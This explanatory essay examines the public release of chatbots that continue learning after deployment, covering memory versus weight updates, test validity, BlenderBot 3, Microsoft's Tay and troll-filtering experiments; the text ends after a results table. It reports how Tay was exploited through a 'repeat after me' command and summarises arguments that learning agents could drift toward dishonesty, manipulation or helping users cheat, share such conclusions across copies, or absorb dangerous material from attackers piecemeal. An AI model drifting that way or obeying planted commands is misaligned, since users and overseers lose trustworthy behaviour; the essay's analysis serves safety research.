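# Justifying the public release of chatbots that keep learning after deployment

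## What does it mean for a chatbot to keep learning after release?

Continual learning in a chatbot is a lasting change in a released system's behaviour caused by its experience in use. The term covers arrangements with rather different risks. In 2022, for example, Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report, describes it in the title as an agent that "continually" learns. According to a footnote to that word, the chatbot would learn over time from data from its conversations, but Meta would train it in "successive large batches" rather than online, meaning while people were talking to it.

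Until Meta released a new version, every visitor used the same trained model. What visitors said could change the model only after Meta's staff had collected it, trained on it and released the result, and they could stop at any of those steps. If the model had updated online, an abusive visitor on Monday could have changed its answers on Tuesday without anyone reviewing the change. The title alone does not show which arrangement Meta chose.

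### Weights, training and the context window

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit in the model influences others. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights.

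Training begins with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Most training uses a huge general collection of text. Shorter rounds follow on chosen material, such as example dialogues or pairs of answers that human raters have compared. The developer saves checkpoints during training, each a complete copy of the weights at one moment. A checkpoint makes it possible to test the same model again a year later, or to go back to it.

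Most chatbots' weights stop changing at release. Telling a model that it did well, for example, changes nothing in its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains. One technical reason for stopping is that new training tends to overwrite the weights that held older knowledge. The loss can be so sudden that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material in with the new, or by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

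The model can draw only on its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. The window holds the current conversation, the developer's standing instructions and any other text the product adds. In the larger versions of BlenderBot 3, the window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, which Transformer puts at some 25 novels.

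### One correction, four kinds of change

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves for the island where she lives. The chatbot answers six o'clock, and she replies that the ferry leaves at five. What happens to her correction depends on how the developer built the system.

If the chatbot only adapts within a conversation, a user's correction stays in the context window, and the model will probably use it for the rest of that chat. No other user benefits. The user can scroll up to see why the answer changed, and can undo the change by opening a new chat. This is not strictly continual learning, because the change doesn't outlast the chat, but users can easily mistake it for learning because the next answer does improve.

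A product with persistent memory also stores notes from its conversations. BlenderBot 3 did this too, and Shuster and colleagues describe the steps. After each turn, the model writes a short summary to store, or a marker meaning that there is nothing to keep. If a user mentions that her cat is black, the stored line is "I have a black cat." At later turns, the model decides whether to consult the store and, if so, selects an entry, which is added to its context window before it writes the reply. The islander's ferry correction would be stored as a similar line. It could be used months later, normally only in her own conversations, and the model's weights would not change. She can read and delete the line if the product shows it to her, but it is harder for her to know when it is affecting a reply. If the ferry company introduces a summer timetable, the chatbot will keep answering five o'clock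 because of the old note.

Batch updating takes longer and affects more users. The developer gathers conversations, filters them, trains a copy of the model on what remains and releases the result as a new checkpoint. The islander's sentence is now one among perhaps millions, so it may have no effect, or the model may start giving every user the right ferry time. The model may also learn something broader than anyone intended, such as a tendency to give way whenever a user objects. Whatever it learns affects everyone and lasts until later training displaces it. Nobody can find the ferry time by inspecting the weights. The developer can return to the earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback, but this also discards everything else the model learned from the batch, including the improvements.

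Online updating has no separate release step. The islander's correction, or a score that an automatic judge derives from it, changes the weights during use, so the next person who asks about the ferry may already get a different answer. If the islander was mistaken or lying, the error may be passed on to that person. To undo the damage, the developer must have saved checkpoints often enough, must notice that something is wrong, and must work out when it started. Restoring an earlier checkpoint also discards everything the model has learned since. A developer could instead confine each online update to the user it came from, for example by giving each user a separate adapter. This protects other users, but the developer must then maintain a version for every user.

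Real systems mix these kinds of learning. BlenderBot 3 adapted within conversations, kept a written memory and was meant to receive batch updates, and the word "continually" covered all three. When a company announces that its chatbot learns from its users, the first question is which kind of learning it means.

### Who gets the change, how far it can go, and who can read it

Memory often belongs to one user and changes to weights often reach everybody, but not always. The database company Weaviate (2026) sells a memory service named Engram that can keep memories separate for each user or serve as shared state for several AI agents. An unrelated company, also named Engram (2026), trains a memory for each customer. Since the customer is an organisation, what the system learns from one department may presumably turn up in another. Whether an update is shared or per-user is therefore a separate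 question from how the system learns. A shared update can spread one person's mistake or malice to strangers, while a per-user update confines it to one place, where the developer is also less likely to notice it.

An update is bounded if the developer has fixed how far the system may move from the version it tested, and unbounded if small changes can keep accumulating. A developer can cap the number of notes, fix the size of an adapter, or return to the original weights at set times. But limiting the size of a change need not limit its effect. In November 2026 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited the weights of a much smaller one. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the small model's score on a 500-problem maths test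 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This is a favourable case, because the edit repaired a known fault and ordinary training does not select weights so precisely. Even so, a limit of one altered weight in a thousand would have allowed Astra to change several times as many weights as it did. To protect users, a bound has to refer to behaviour, for instance by requiring the updated system to refuse whatever the tested one refused. Notes need such a bound too, since a single stored sentence can act as a standing instruction.

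Forms of learning also differ in whether a person can read what changed. Plain-language notes are readable, but even a specialist would struggle to tell from a model's weights what sort of model they belonged to, as Hindustan Times explains. The MIT group claims that Astra did better, and recognised from the weights alone that one model had been trained to play the video game Pong. That is encouraging for inspection, but the models in these examples were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and nobody has shown the same for a full-sized chatbot. Changes stored as "memory" are not always readable either. The company Engram produces its memories by training a model to compress what it has studied, and a customer should not expect to be able to read the result. Even plain sentences become hard to check when there are thousands of them, and reading a sentence does not show how the model will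 apply it.

### What a test result describes

Before release, developers run evaluations, which score the system's answers to a fixed set of questions or tasks. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, for example by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions. If an updated version must pass these tests before it reaches users, the tests form a release gate.

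RELAI (2026), for example, sells tools for maintaining AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as chat). Its platform turns past failures into cases it can replay. As it searches for changes to an agent's prompts, tools, memory or code, it tests each proposed change against this growing set of cases. The company itself reports that one financial agent's validation score rose from 39% to 80%, but that score measures success at the job, not safety. Such tests should be good at catching recorded faults that return, but they are much less useful against new ones.

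A test of a chatbot with memory is a test of its weights, *W*, together with its stored memory, *M*. Suppose the developer tests (*W*₀, *M*₀), where *M*₀ is an empty store. Six months later, one user is talking to (*W*₀, *M*₁), where *M*₁ holds her notes, and another is talking to (*W*₀, *M*₂). A batch update then changes the weights to *W*₁ for both of them. If a product has a million users who all have memories, it may exist as a million such pairs, of which the developer has tested one or a handful.

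The old result still holds for (*W*₀, *M*₀). How well it applies to the other pairs depends on the update procedure, meaning the data, filters, algorithm and limits that determine how experience changes the chatbot. If the memory can hold only a name and a preference for kilometres, the result probably still applies well, but if it can hold free text that the model will treat as instructions, the developer needs separate evidence. With online updating, *W* itself changes between tests, and the developer may have no chance to run the gate without halting updates or holding each one back until that update passes.

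A columnist in Mint wrote in October 2026 that an evaluation before release shows what a model could do on the day of the test. He cited research from 2025 in which a model with one billion parameters wrote its own training notes and updated its weights on them. It had solved none of the puzzles in a test set before the update, and it solved over 70% afterwards. The result is weak evidence about chatbots in general, because the model was small and the set of puzzles was narrow. But it shows why a developer should not assume that a low score on a dangerous task will stay low when the model's weights can still change.

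Learning from the public can also make a chatbot's test results unreliable. Machine learning students are taught to keep test material out of training, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi called mixing the two "almost a sin", Transformer reported, and warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that learn after deployment. A test from last month is still decent evidence if the system has barely changed, but somebody has to show that this is so and that users have not been feeding it the test questions.

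### What is available at the end of 2026

The Mint columnist also claimed that laboratories freeze their models' weights at release and have yet to ship models that change them in use. This still appears to be true of general chatbots in early December 2026. The newest include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Neon, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *AI #195* in November. Their release as named versions is weak evidence that their weights are fixed, since a company could alter a model without renaming it. But no large laboratory seems to have announced a general chatbot whose weights change while the public uses it. Developers can still update in batches without such an announcement, by training each new version on conversations with the last one where their terms permit it.

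Persistent memory, by contrast, is already an ordinary product. Meta's Muse Wonder models, announced on 12 October, have an Active Memory feature that keeps a user's context for weeks or months, according to The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model*, and developers can already use them. Weaviate has had its memory service on general sale since June and offers a template for "continual learning", although the service learns by updating a store of extracted facts. *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a September 2026 overview from Gradient Flow, counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning from use. It predicts that cheap and reversible forms, such as memories and revised instructions, will spread well before routine changes to weights.

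The Mint column leaves out one part of the market, where businesses can buy tools that update a model's weights based on its use. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, had opened its training platform to the public. A customer takes an openly available model, connects the platform to its own work applications and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically, though the founders insist that people keep control of the process. Because the data are collected before the retraining, this looks like batch updating with much of the labour removed. It serves businesses that want a specialised tool. Thinking Machines Lab sells a related service, Tinker, which lets developers adjust models to their needs. That counts as continual learning only if the training data come from the system's use, so a firm that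 trains a model once on its old contracts has only customised it.

So far, other systems exist only as announcements, trials or experiments. Engram is testing its learned memory with Microsoft inside Microsoft 365. In August, *Investment from Nvidia and a Launch Date* (Assaf Gilad, 2026), an article in the Hebrew edition of Globes, reported that Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was close to launching a product meant to adapt to each user in real time. That would be close to what the Mint columnist had in mind, but the article leaves open whether the adapting would happen in the weights. Large investments are a poor guide to whether a company has released a product. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* noted that of 29 new AI laboratories that had raised $23 billion between them, fewer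 than 35% had released anything commercial.

A preprint of 16 November describes the most literal case of a model changing itself, which is also the furthest from a product. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the researchers want a person to approve every version that a model makes of itself.

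The columnist supposed that safety concerns were probably all that kept laboratories from shipping such models. The technical record suggests that laboratories also have yet to solve catastrophic forgetting. Google's Nested Learning, a 2025 design in which some weights update quickly while others hold steady, drew wide attention as a possible solution. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

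## Why do developers release a chatbot that will go on changing?

A chatbot that stays as its developer tested it is easier to vouch for than one that changes, so developers need a reason to release the changing kind. People commonly offer five. First, users provide better training data than paid workers do. Second, users' conversations expose faults that no one in a laboratory would foresee. Third, an open release lets outside researchers study the system. Fourth, releasing the technology to the public in small steps gives society time to adjust. Fifth, learning during use makes a system more useful.

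Company announcements tend not to distinguish between these reasons, but they justify rather different kinds of release. Some would justify a release to only a few hundred invited testers. Some only require the developer to watch people use the chatbot and fix what goes wrong, which it can do without training the chatbot on anything they said.

### Better data and harder tests

When Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022, its main argument was that conversations with real users would provide better training data. Most public collections of chatbot conversations came from studies in which researchers paid people to talk to a model. Shuster and colleagues object that this is expensive to do in bulk and, more seriously, that the researchers' instructions largely determine what the conversations are about. A paid worker might have to play an assigned role for fifteen messages,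 while someone using a chatbot by choice may want a recipe, company or an argument, and may want something else next year. A model trained on the paid conversations therefore gets better at satisfying paid workers. The group had already seen large improvements from training a model on what real players typed in LIGHT, a fantasy text-adventure game it had put online.

This argument supports learning from users, since the data improve the model only once somebody trains on them. It supports admitting everyone less strongly, because invited testers who used the chatbot as they pleased for a month would also supply natural conversations, although people who accept such invitations are probably not typical. It does not favour online updating. The experiments on learning from feedback that Meta cited at the release had used paid workers, so the advantage of real users was still a prediction. Shuster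 and colleagues concede that real users may not care enough to give good feedback and that some will be hostile, as happened with Microsoft's Tay.

Meta also presented public use as a test. The company argued that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation, and its announcement called the live demo "the most stringent safety test". This argument has some merit, because red-teamers look for failures they can imagine, and users run into others. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that developers would probably not have thought to test. Someone told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, labelled "chronic back pain", and the person concluded that it was fine to drink until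 ten.

But the person was a participant in a study, and a research assistant was in the conversation to ask what the answer had meant, so recruited testers can produce surprises too. The case for a larger audience is that it is more likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose a chatbot goes badly wrong once in 10,000 conversations. If 300 testers hold ten conversations each, the chance that at least one of them encounters the failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations within days of opening its demo, and the failure would occur about seven times in that many. Someone would still have to notice it, and only a quarter of participants gave any feedback.

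A developer could get the benefit of many testers by admitting people in stages, a few hundred and then a few thousand, and stopping when something bad turns up. That benefit is a reason to observe the model, but not to let it learn during the test. There is some reason to keep the model fixed, because a tester who finds a dangerous answer needs the same system afterward to find out what caused it.

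### Outside research and gradual exposure

Meta's open-science argument began with a complaint about secrecy. Google's researchers had cited safety when they declined to offer a public demo of Meena, their 2020 chatbot. As Dinan and colleagues point out, Google did not share the model either, which made its experiments hard for others to reproduce. Meta published BlenderBot 3's code, training datasets and two smaller models, and promised to release conversations and updated checkpoints later, which it largely did. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, from Meta's dialogue research platform ParlAI, presents both BlenderBot 3x, a successor trained on feedback from the public demo, and data from users who had agreed to share their conversations.

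Researchers need a fixed version of the chatbot to study, though, and they don't need the general public to have it too. Meta, for example, let visitors to its demo chat with the largest model but gave the weights only to approved applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. Research on learning itself, which was Meta's subject, requires a system that learns from someone, but consenting volunteers could fill that role. Batch updating suits scientific openness because each batch leaves a checkpoint and a dataset to examine. Private memories are harder to open to study, since outsiders could learn how a million of them affect a chatbot only by reading them or relying on the developer's account.

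OpenAI is the company most associated with gradual exposure, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI would give people, governments and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt to it and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with a plan to release nothing until it had built a superintelligent system, but in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI in steps. He also described the eventual system as a very able learner whose release would itself include a period of trial and error as it learned jobs.

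Unlike the arguments from data and testing, this one requires public release, since society cannot adjust to a system that only invited testers have seen. It also requires recognisable steps, because when a company releases a named version, journalists can try it, customers can complain and a regulator can ask for a delay before the next one. Online updating may proceed by small changes and still give people outside the company no moment at which to react. The argument therefore fits a series of fixed versions better than a system that changes between announcements. The "learning" in iterative deployment is mostly done by people, both the developer's staff and the public, and they can learn a good deal from a model with frozen weights. Sutskever's version is different because his system could not do its work without learning.

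### The cost of a chatbot that cannot learn

Patel has argued that last point more forcefully than anyone. Transformer reports that he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and that Sutskever agreed with him. His fullest argument, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, begins with how laboratories train models now. A model attempts a task a thousand times in parallel, each time in an identical copy of the environment, and a program checks which attempts succeeded. This works for coding. It works less well for shopping, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand automated shoppers, so a laboratory has to build an imitation of the site. It does not work at all for winning a court case or an election, because each attempt happens once, takes months, and can't be rerun with one move changed.

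Patel argues that a model can learn such work only from real use, and that laboratories discard what their models could learn from it. He estimates that serving users takes 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power, none of which improves the model. He compares the resulting model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. He thinks keeping the lessons as text in the context window would not solve the problem, because the text keeps growing and because people can apply old lessons to new cases partly by compressing what they learn.

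The startup Engram, which launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, makes a more commercial version of this case. Its chief executive, Dan Biderman, complained that whatever an AI knows about a customer is improvised, "a sticky note about your past". Part of the problem is how much computer memory a model needs to read documents. According to Engram, a 70,000-word contract takes up about 400 kilobytes as text, but a model's internal record of it can exceed 100 gigabytes. Engram does the reading once, in advance, when it trains a memory for the customer. It claims to match or beat leading models with up to 100 times fewer tokens.

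Other projects focus on individual users. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that First Person Labs, another startup, thinks models can become more personal than existing memory features make them. ChatGPT already remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, keeps notes on its users' preferences. *Guardian Angel*, a proposal on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, goes further and describes an assistant that asks one person for corrections and updates its weights for that person in real time. But the proposal suggests starting with power users, because such an assistant would need strong protection against attackers.

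If the complaint is that the system doesn't learn, the system has to learn, and observation is no substitute. But it need not learn by changing its weights. Patel himself gives the opposing argument that further training might be unnecessary if a context window could hold an employee's first six months at work. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) offers some unexpected support for this. The company gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them to use the notes well through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points on its benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. These are a vendor's own results in three workspaces, but if they hold up elsewhere, a developer could train a model once to use notes, test it, freeze its weights and let only the notes grow.

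A personal memory benefits the person who wants one, so the developer can offer it only to volunteers. Patel's more ambitious argument from usefulness is harder to limit to volunteers. He says that models in training are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples. If that is even roughly right, one user's working life contains too little material to teach a model much, and a laboratory without a more efficient method would want to pool the experience of millions of users to update a model they all share.

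### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it

Meta asked its visitors for consent. They had to be over 18, accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke it deliberately. Meta recorded their conversations for research by default, but Shuster and colleagues say that visitors could untick a box to prevent this. This seems adequate as consent to a conversation with an experimental chatbot, since an adult who read the terms knew roughly what to expect.

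The terms bound only the people who accepted them. In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that Meta was defending the chatbot after it gave some antisemitic replies. Those replies insulted Jewish people, who had not agreed to anything. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said that the replies were painful to see but that public demos were necessary for building robust systems. She may have been right, but if so, some of the harm from building those systems fell on people outside the experiment.

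Continued learning adds two more groups of people affected by the release. They are later users, who receive whatever the model picked up from earlier ones, and early users who come back, because someone who accepted the terms in August agreed to a description of the chatbot as it was then. When an organisation buys a shared memory, its managers sign the contract, and its employees may find that the system has learned from their work whether or not they wanted it to. Dinan and colleagues ask of any release who bears the burdens and who benefits. They also note that a person may give up private information now for a better system later. With shared updates, the benefit may go to a stranger instead, and the developer gains either way.

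### A release framework, applied to a system that changes

Dinan and colleagues wrote their framework to help researchers decide whether and how to release a conversational model. They do not mean it to block useful research except in extreme cases. It has eight parts. Researchers state the intended use, identify the audience, imagine the likely benefits and harms, and then test for them. They also seek views from outside the team, set policies on access and use, tell people what kind of system they are using, and set up a way to use complaints to improve it. Dinan and colleagues apply the framework to two invented cases: sharing a model's weights with other researchers, and opening a small demo on a website.

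Meta did both of these things a year later, and Y-Lan Boureau co-wrote both the framework and the BlenderBot 3 report. Shuster and colleagues cite the framework when they explain their releases. The citation does not show that Meta worked through all eight parts, but the age limit, warnings and feedback buttons are in keeping with it. Dinan and colleagues imagined a demo for a small group, perhaps behind a password, that would close after a set number of users. Meta instead opened its site to adults across the United States and advertised it a little.

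The framework handles a fixed model well. For one that learns, several of its parts need more work:

- **Use and audience.** The framework asks whether releasing the model in the planned way is necessary for the intended use. A developer of a learning system should ask the same about the learning. The audience now supplies training material as well as receiving answers, so a demo that attracts mostly bored teenagers or mostly programmers will turn into a different chatbot.
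- **Harms and tests.** Researchers have to imagine what the model might learn, in addition to what it does already. Dinan and colleagues suggest estimating how often a model misbehaves and trying it on a small group first. A developer that updates online would also have to test the update procedure, for instance by feeding it hostile conversations to see what comes out.
- **Policies and transparency.** The power to withdraw access is no longer enough, because the developer also needs to be able to stop the learning and roll it back. A model card, the standard summary of a model's uses and limits, needs a date and a record of changes, and users need to hear about changes that affect what they agreed to.

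The largest difference is that users' feedback can introduce new problems when a chatbot learns from it. In the framework, feedback helps to fix problems, because users report them and researchers consider releasing a better version. Feedback that a chatbot learns from therefore needs the same scrutiny as the original release, including the questions about who is supplying it and what harm it could do. Dinan and colleagues favour adaptable systems, partly because a society's values change, and nothing in their framework rules out continual learning. But they assume in their examples that a researcher reads the complaints and decides what to do about them, which doesn't happen with online updating.

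### The case against unbounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum analysis, contains the most direct objection to releasing chatbots that keep learning. It expresses the hope that companies will not give the public agents with unbounded updates. It considers the danger greater if nobody can read the updates, and greater still if many copies of the agent share them.

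The first concern is that a developer can pick training tasks that don't reward bad conduct before release, but afterwards the rewards depend on the agent's job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people in sales often become more manipulative, so an agent that learns to succeed at such work may go the same way. The analysis cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do what a simulated student wanted, which was to get help cheating on homework without obvious signs of AI authorship.

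A second concern is that an agent's conclusions would last. An agent that has to be both helpful and honest will sometimes be unable to be fully both, and it may settle the conflict by ranking one above the other. An agent with lasting memory could keep that ranking and apply it everywhere, and if copies share a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to all of them. This is the most speculative part of the case, and those who make it acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

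The analysis is strongest on testing, where its argument holds even if agents never reflect on anything. A developer can fill an agent's memory with invented material before release, but it is much harder to invent months of connected events like those in real use. Regular tests during deployment would be expensive, and a company might skip them and hope that the old results still apply. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data has a similar weakness, because the agent may later learn it from an attacker who supplies it in small, innocent-looking pieces.

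The best reply accepts most of this and changes the design, so that the agent stores what it learns as text, within limits, and keeps each user's updates separate. The analysis expresses cautious optimism that testing before release will be enough for text-based systems with sufficiently tight limits. It also describes some advantages of continual learning: readable memories would give monitors something new to inspect, and a developer could correct a fault soon after it appeared. However, a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct equally well.

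Neither design change is a complete answer. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer who welcomes personalised models, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that AI now relies on static weights to build trust, and that a model which keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Updating the model separately for each user makes that certain. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that always tells people what they most want to hear. If it learned to do this separately for each user, no two users would see the same fault. Storing what a chatbot learns as text carries a different risk, because an agent could copy files that define its behaviour more easily than it could copy its weights.

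Companies may also not accept the limits. According to the analysis, open-source developers are likely to release unbounded agents once the methods are common, and if those agents are much more capable, commercial developers will feel pressure to follow. This forecast does not show that the release would be safe. The strength of the pressure depends on how much the limits reduce the agents' usefulness. Engram's results with notes suggest that the loss may be modest for office work, while Patel's argument implies that it will be large for work that nobody can simulate.

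The analysis accepts that unbounded changes to weights may be necessary for the hardest problems, such as research in mathematics or cancer. It predicts that a company would keep such an agent mostly in-house, share it with a few highly trusted partners, and give the public frequent snapshots that have passed full testing. Few people would use an agent for such research, and most of them would be experts who can negotiate terms and report faults. So even the strongest case for unbounded learning only supports releasing the agent to a small number of laboratories. The public could benefit from what the agent learned without using a system that was still changing.

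## Can a chatbot learn from the public without learning from people who abuse it?

A developer that trains a chatbot on messages from the public will be training it partly on messages from people who want it to go wrong. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Tay may have learned some of its racism from its users, but the evidence is weaker than the fame of that story suggests. Later experiments provide better evidence on whether a developer can keep the useful lessons and discard the abusive ones.

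### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the manner of a teenage girl. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and it wanted to know whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Getting smarter sounds like an update shared by all users and tailoring sounds like a per-user one, but Microsoft released few details about how either worked.

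The known details of Microsoft's preparation come from an apology that Peter Lee, its head of research, published two days after Tay's launch. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions. Once his team was comfortable with how Tay dealt with those users, it wanted a larger group, because it expected more interaction to make the AI "better and better". The team saw Twitter as the obvious place to find that larger group.

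According to Lee, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability in Tay within 24 hours. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay's output included the claim that the Holocaust never happened and offensive terms for a well-known female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline. Lee apologised, accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

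Tay came back online five days later. According to Fortune (2016), it tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had put Tay online by accident during testing, and took it down again. Nobody has blamed the incident on learning, but it matters for any developer that offers withdrawal as a safeguard, because a week after the launch Microsoft could not reliably control whether its chatbot was talking to the public.

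### How much of it had Tay learned?

Microsoft first attributed Tay's behavior to learning, saying in a statement that Ingram quotes, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A day later Lee wrote about a vulnerability instead, without saying what it was. The two explanations call for different repairs. Microsoft needed a new update procedure if Tay had absorbed abuse from its users, but if people had found a trick that made Tay say things, removing the trick might have been enough.

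Anyone could make Tay post whatever they wanted by telling it "repeat after me," as Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason. Once people discovered this, message-board regulars were soon feeding it the most offensive things they could think of. The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had just typed. Its report, which the AI Incident Database preserves, adds that some of the stranger remarks came unprompted. For instance, in the middle of an unremarkable chat, Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais by connecting him with Hitler.

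*Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that repetition explains nearly everything that went wrong with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which it says was "backdoored, not turned". The post draws on an investigation by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University. Thomas thought that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot replies, or something like it, and that Microsoft had left in an old "repeat after me" rule that ordinary software checks should have removed. He did not have access to Tay's code, but if he was right, Tay repeated what users told it to say without learning anything from the command.

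The opposing view appears in PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry on Tay from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and the attackers used "repeat after me" to skew that data towards racist language. This is plausible, given what Microsoft had said about learning from conversation. But it implies that Tay later reused phrases it had been told to repeat when replying to other people, and nobody seems to have published a clear example of that.

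Tay's unprompted remarks do not prove that it learned from its attackers either. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and a program that assembles sentences from a large stock of internet text can mention Hitler in an answer about a comedian without a troll's influence. To prove that Tay had learned, someone would have to compare its answers to the same harmless questions in the morning and in the evening, or examine a record of what had changed inside it. Microsoft does not appear to have released the data for either test. Many of the worst tweets were repetition, and an unknown share of the rest may have come from learning.

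Tay is therefore weak evidence that online updating can corrupt a chatbot in a day, but much better evidence that a public chatbot will face organised abuse within hours, whether or not it learns.

### What Microsoft's tests were looking for

Lee described the stress tests as meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Such tests measure whether the person chatting enjoys the conversation, and someone who has just made a corporate chatbot post a slur probably does. The tweets harmed the people they insulted and those who had to read them, but the tests would not count those people.

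Microsoft says that it had prepared for many types of misuse. Besides its filters, it had given Tay canned replies on some contentious subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. But volunteers in a user study mostly want to help, and they do not usually share tricks with each other. On Twitter, one person could find the command and thousands could learn it the same evening.

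Lee also doesn't mention any test of the learning itself. The filters and user studies, as he describes them, deal with how the chatbot currently behaves. If Microsoft expected conversation to improve Tay, it had reason to test whether hostile conversation could make Tay worse. It may have run such a test and left it out of a short apology. Microsoft could not have answered this question from XiaoIce's good record in China, because XiaoIce had talked with a different public.

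Lee concluded that good AI takes repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums". Twitter users had found in a day what Microsoft's studies had missed. But this, like Meta's later argument for its demo, is a reason to watch how a chatbot behaves in public without showing that it should learn there.

### Judging the message or judging the person

Six years later, Meta planned to train on conversations from the public demo of BlenderBot 3 and had to decide whose conversations to trust. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem, dividing users into helpers, who give honest feedback, and trolls, who give careless or malicious feedback. In a sample from the demo, paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages in the sample, to be rude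 or inappropriate.

To compare filters, the researchers needed data in which they knew who was lying. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages that paid workers had written for an earlier project, each reliably labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A tenth of the messages are unsafe. Half are deliberately hard to judge, such as an insult that contains no rude words. For each experiment, the researchers draw 200 messages, assign about ten to each simulated user, and corrupt the labels of the users who play trolls.

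They then train a classifier, a small model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, and test it on 1,000 clean messages. Since 900 of these are safe, a model that labels everything safe would be right 90% of the time but catch no unsafe messages. The researchers therefore average the classifier's accuracy on the safe messages with its accuracy on the unsafe ones. By this measure, a model that labels everything safe scores 50%.

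All the main filters begin with the same cross-check. The researchers divide the training data into several parts, train a model on all but one, and have it label the part it has not seen. Where the model's label differs from the user's, one of them is presumably wrong. The simplest filter drops every message on which they disagree, whether it came from a helper who slipped once or a troll who has lied eight times in ten.

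The other approach is to discard everything from users who disagree with the model too often. This also discards some correct labels, because most trolls in SafetyMix label some of their messages correctly. Ju and colleagues therefore also tried a combined filter, which discards everything from the worst users and then drops other users' messages only where the label disagrees with the model. The table gives the classifier's error when half the users are trolls. The last column shows the error if the developer could remove the trolls' bad data perfectly, which is possible only in an experiment.

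| Who is in the data | What the trolls do | No filter | Message filter | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | – | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | The same, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
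| Unsafe trolls | Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
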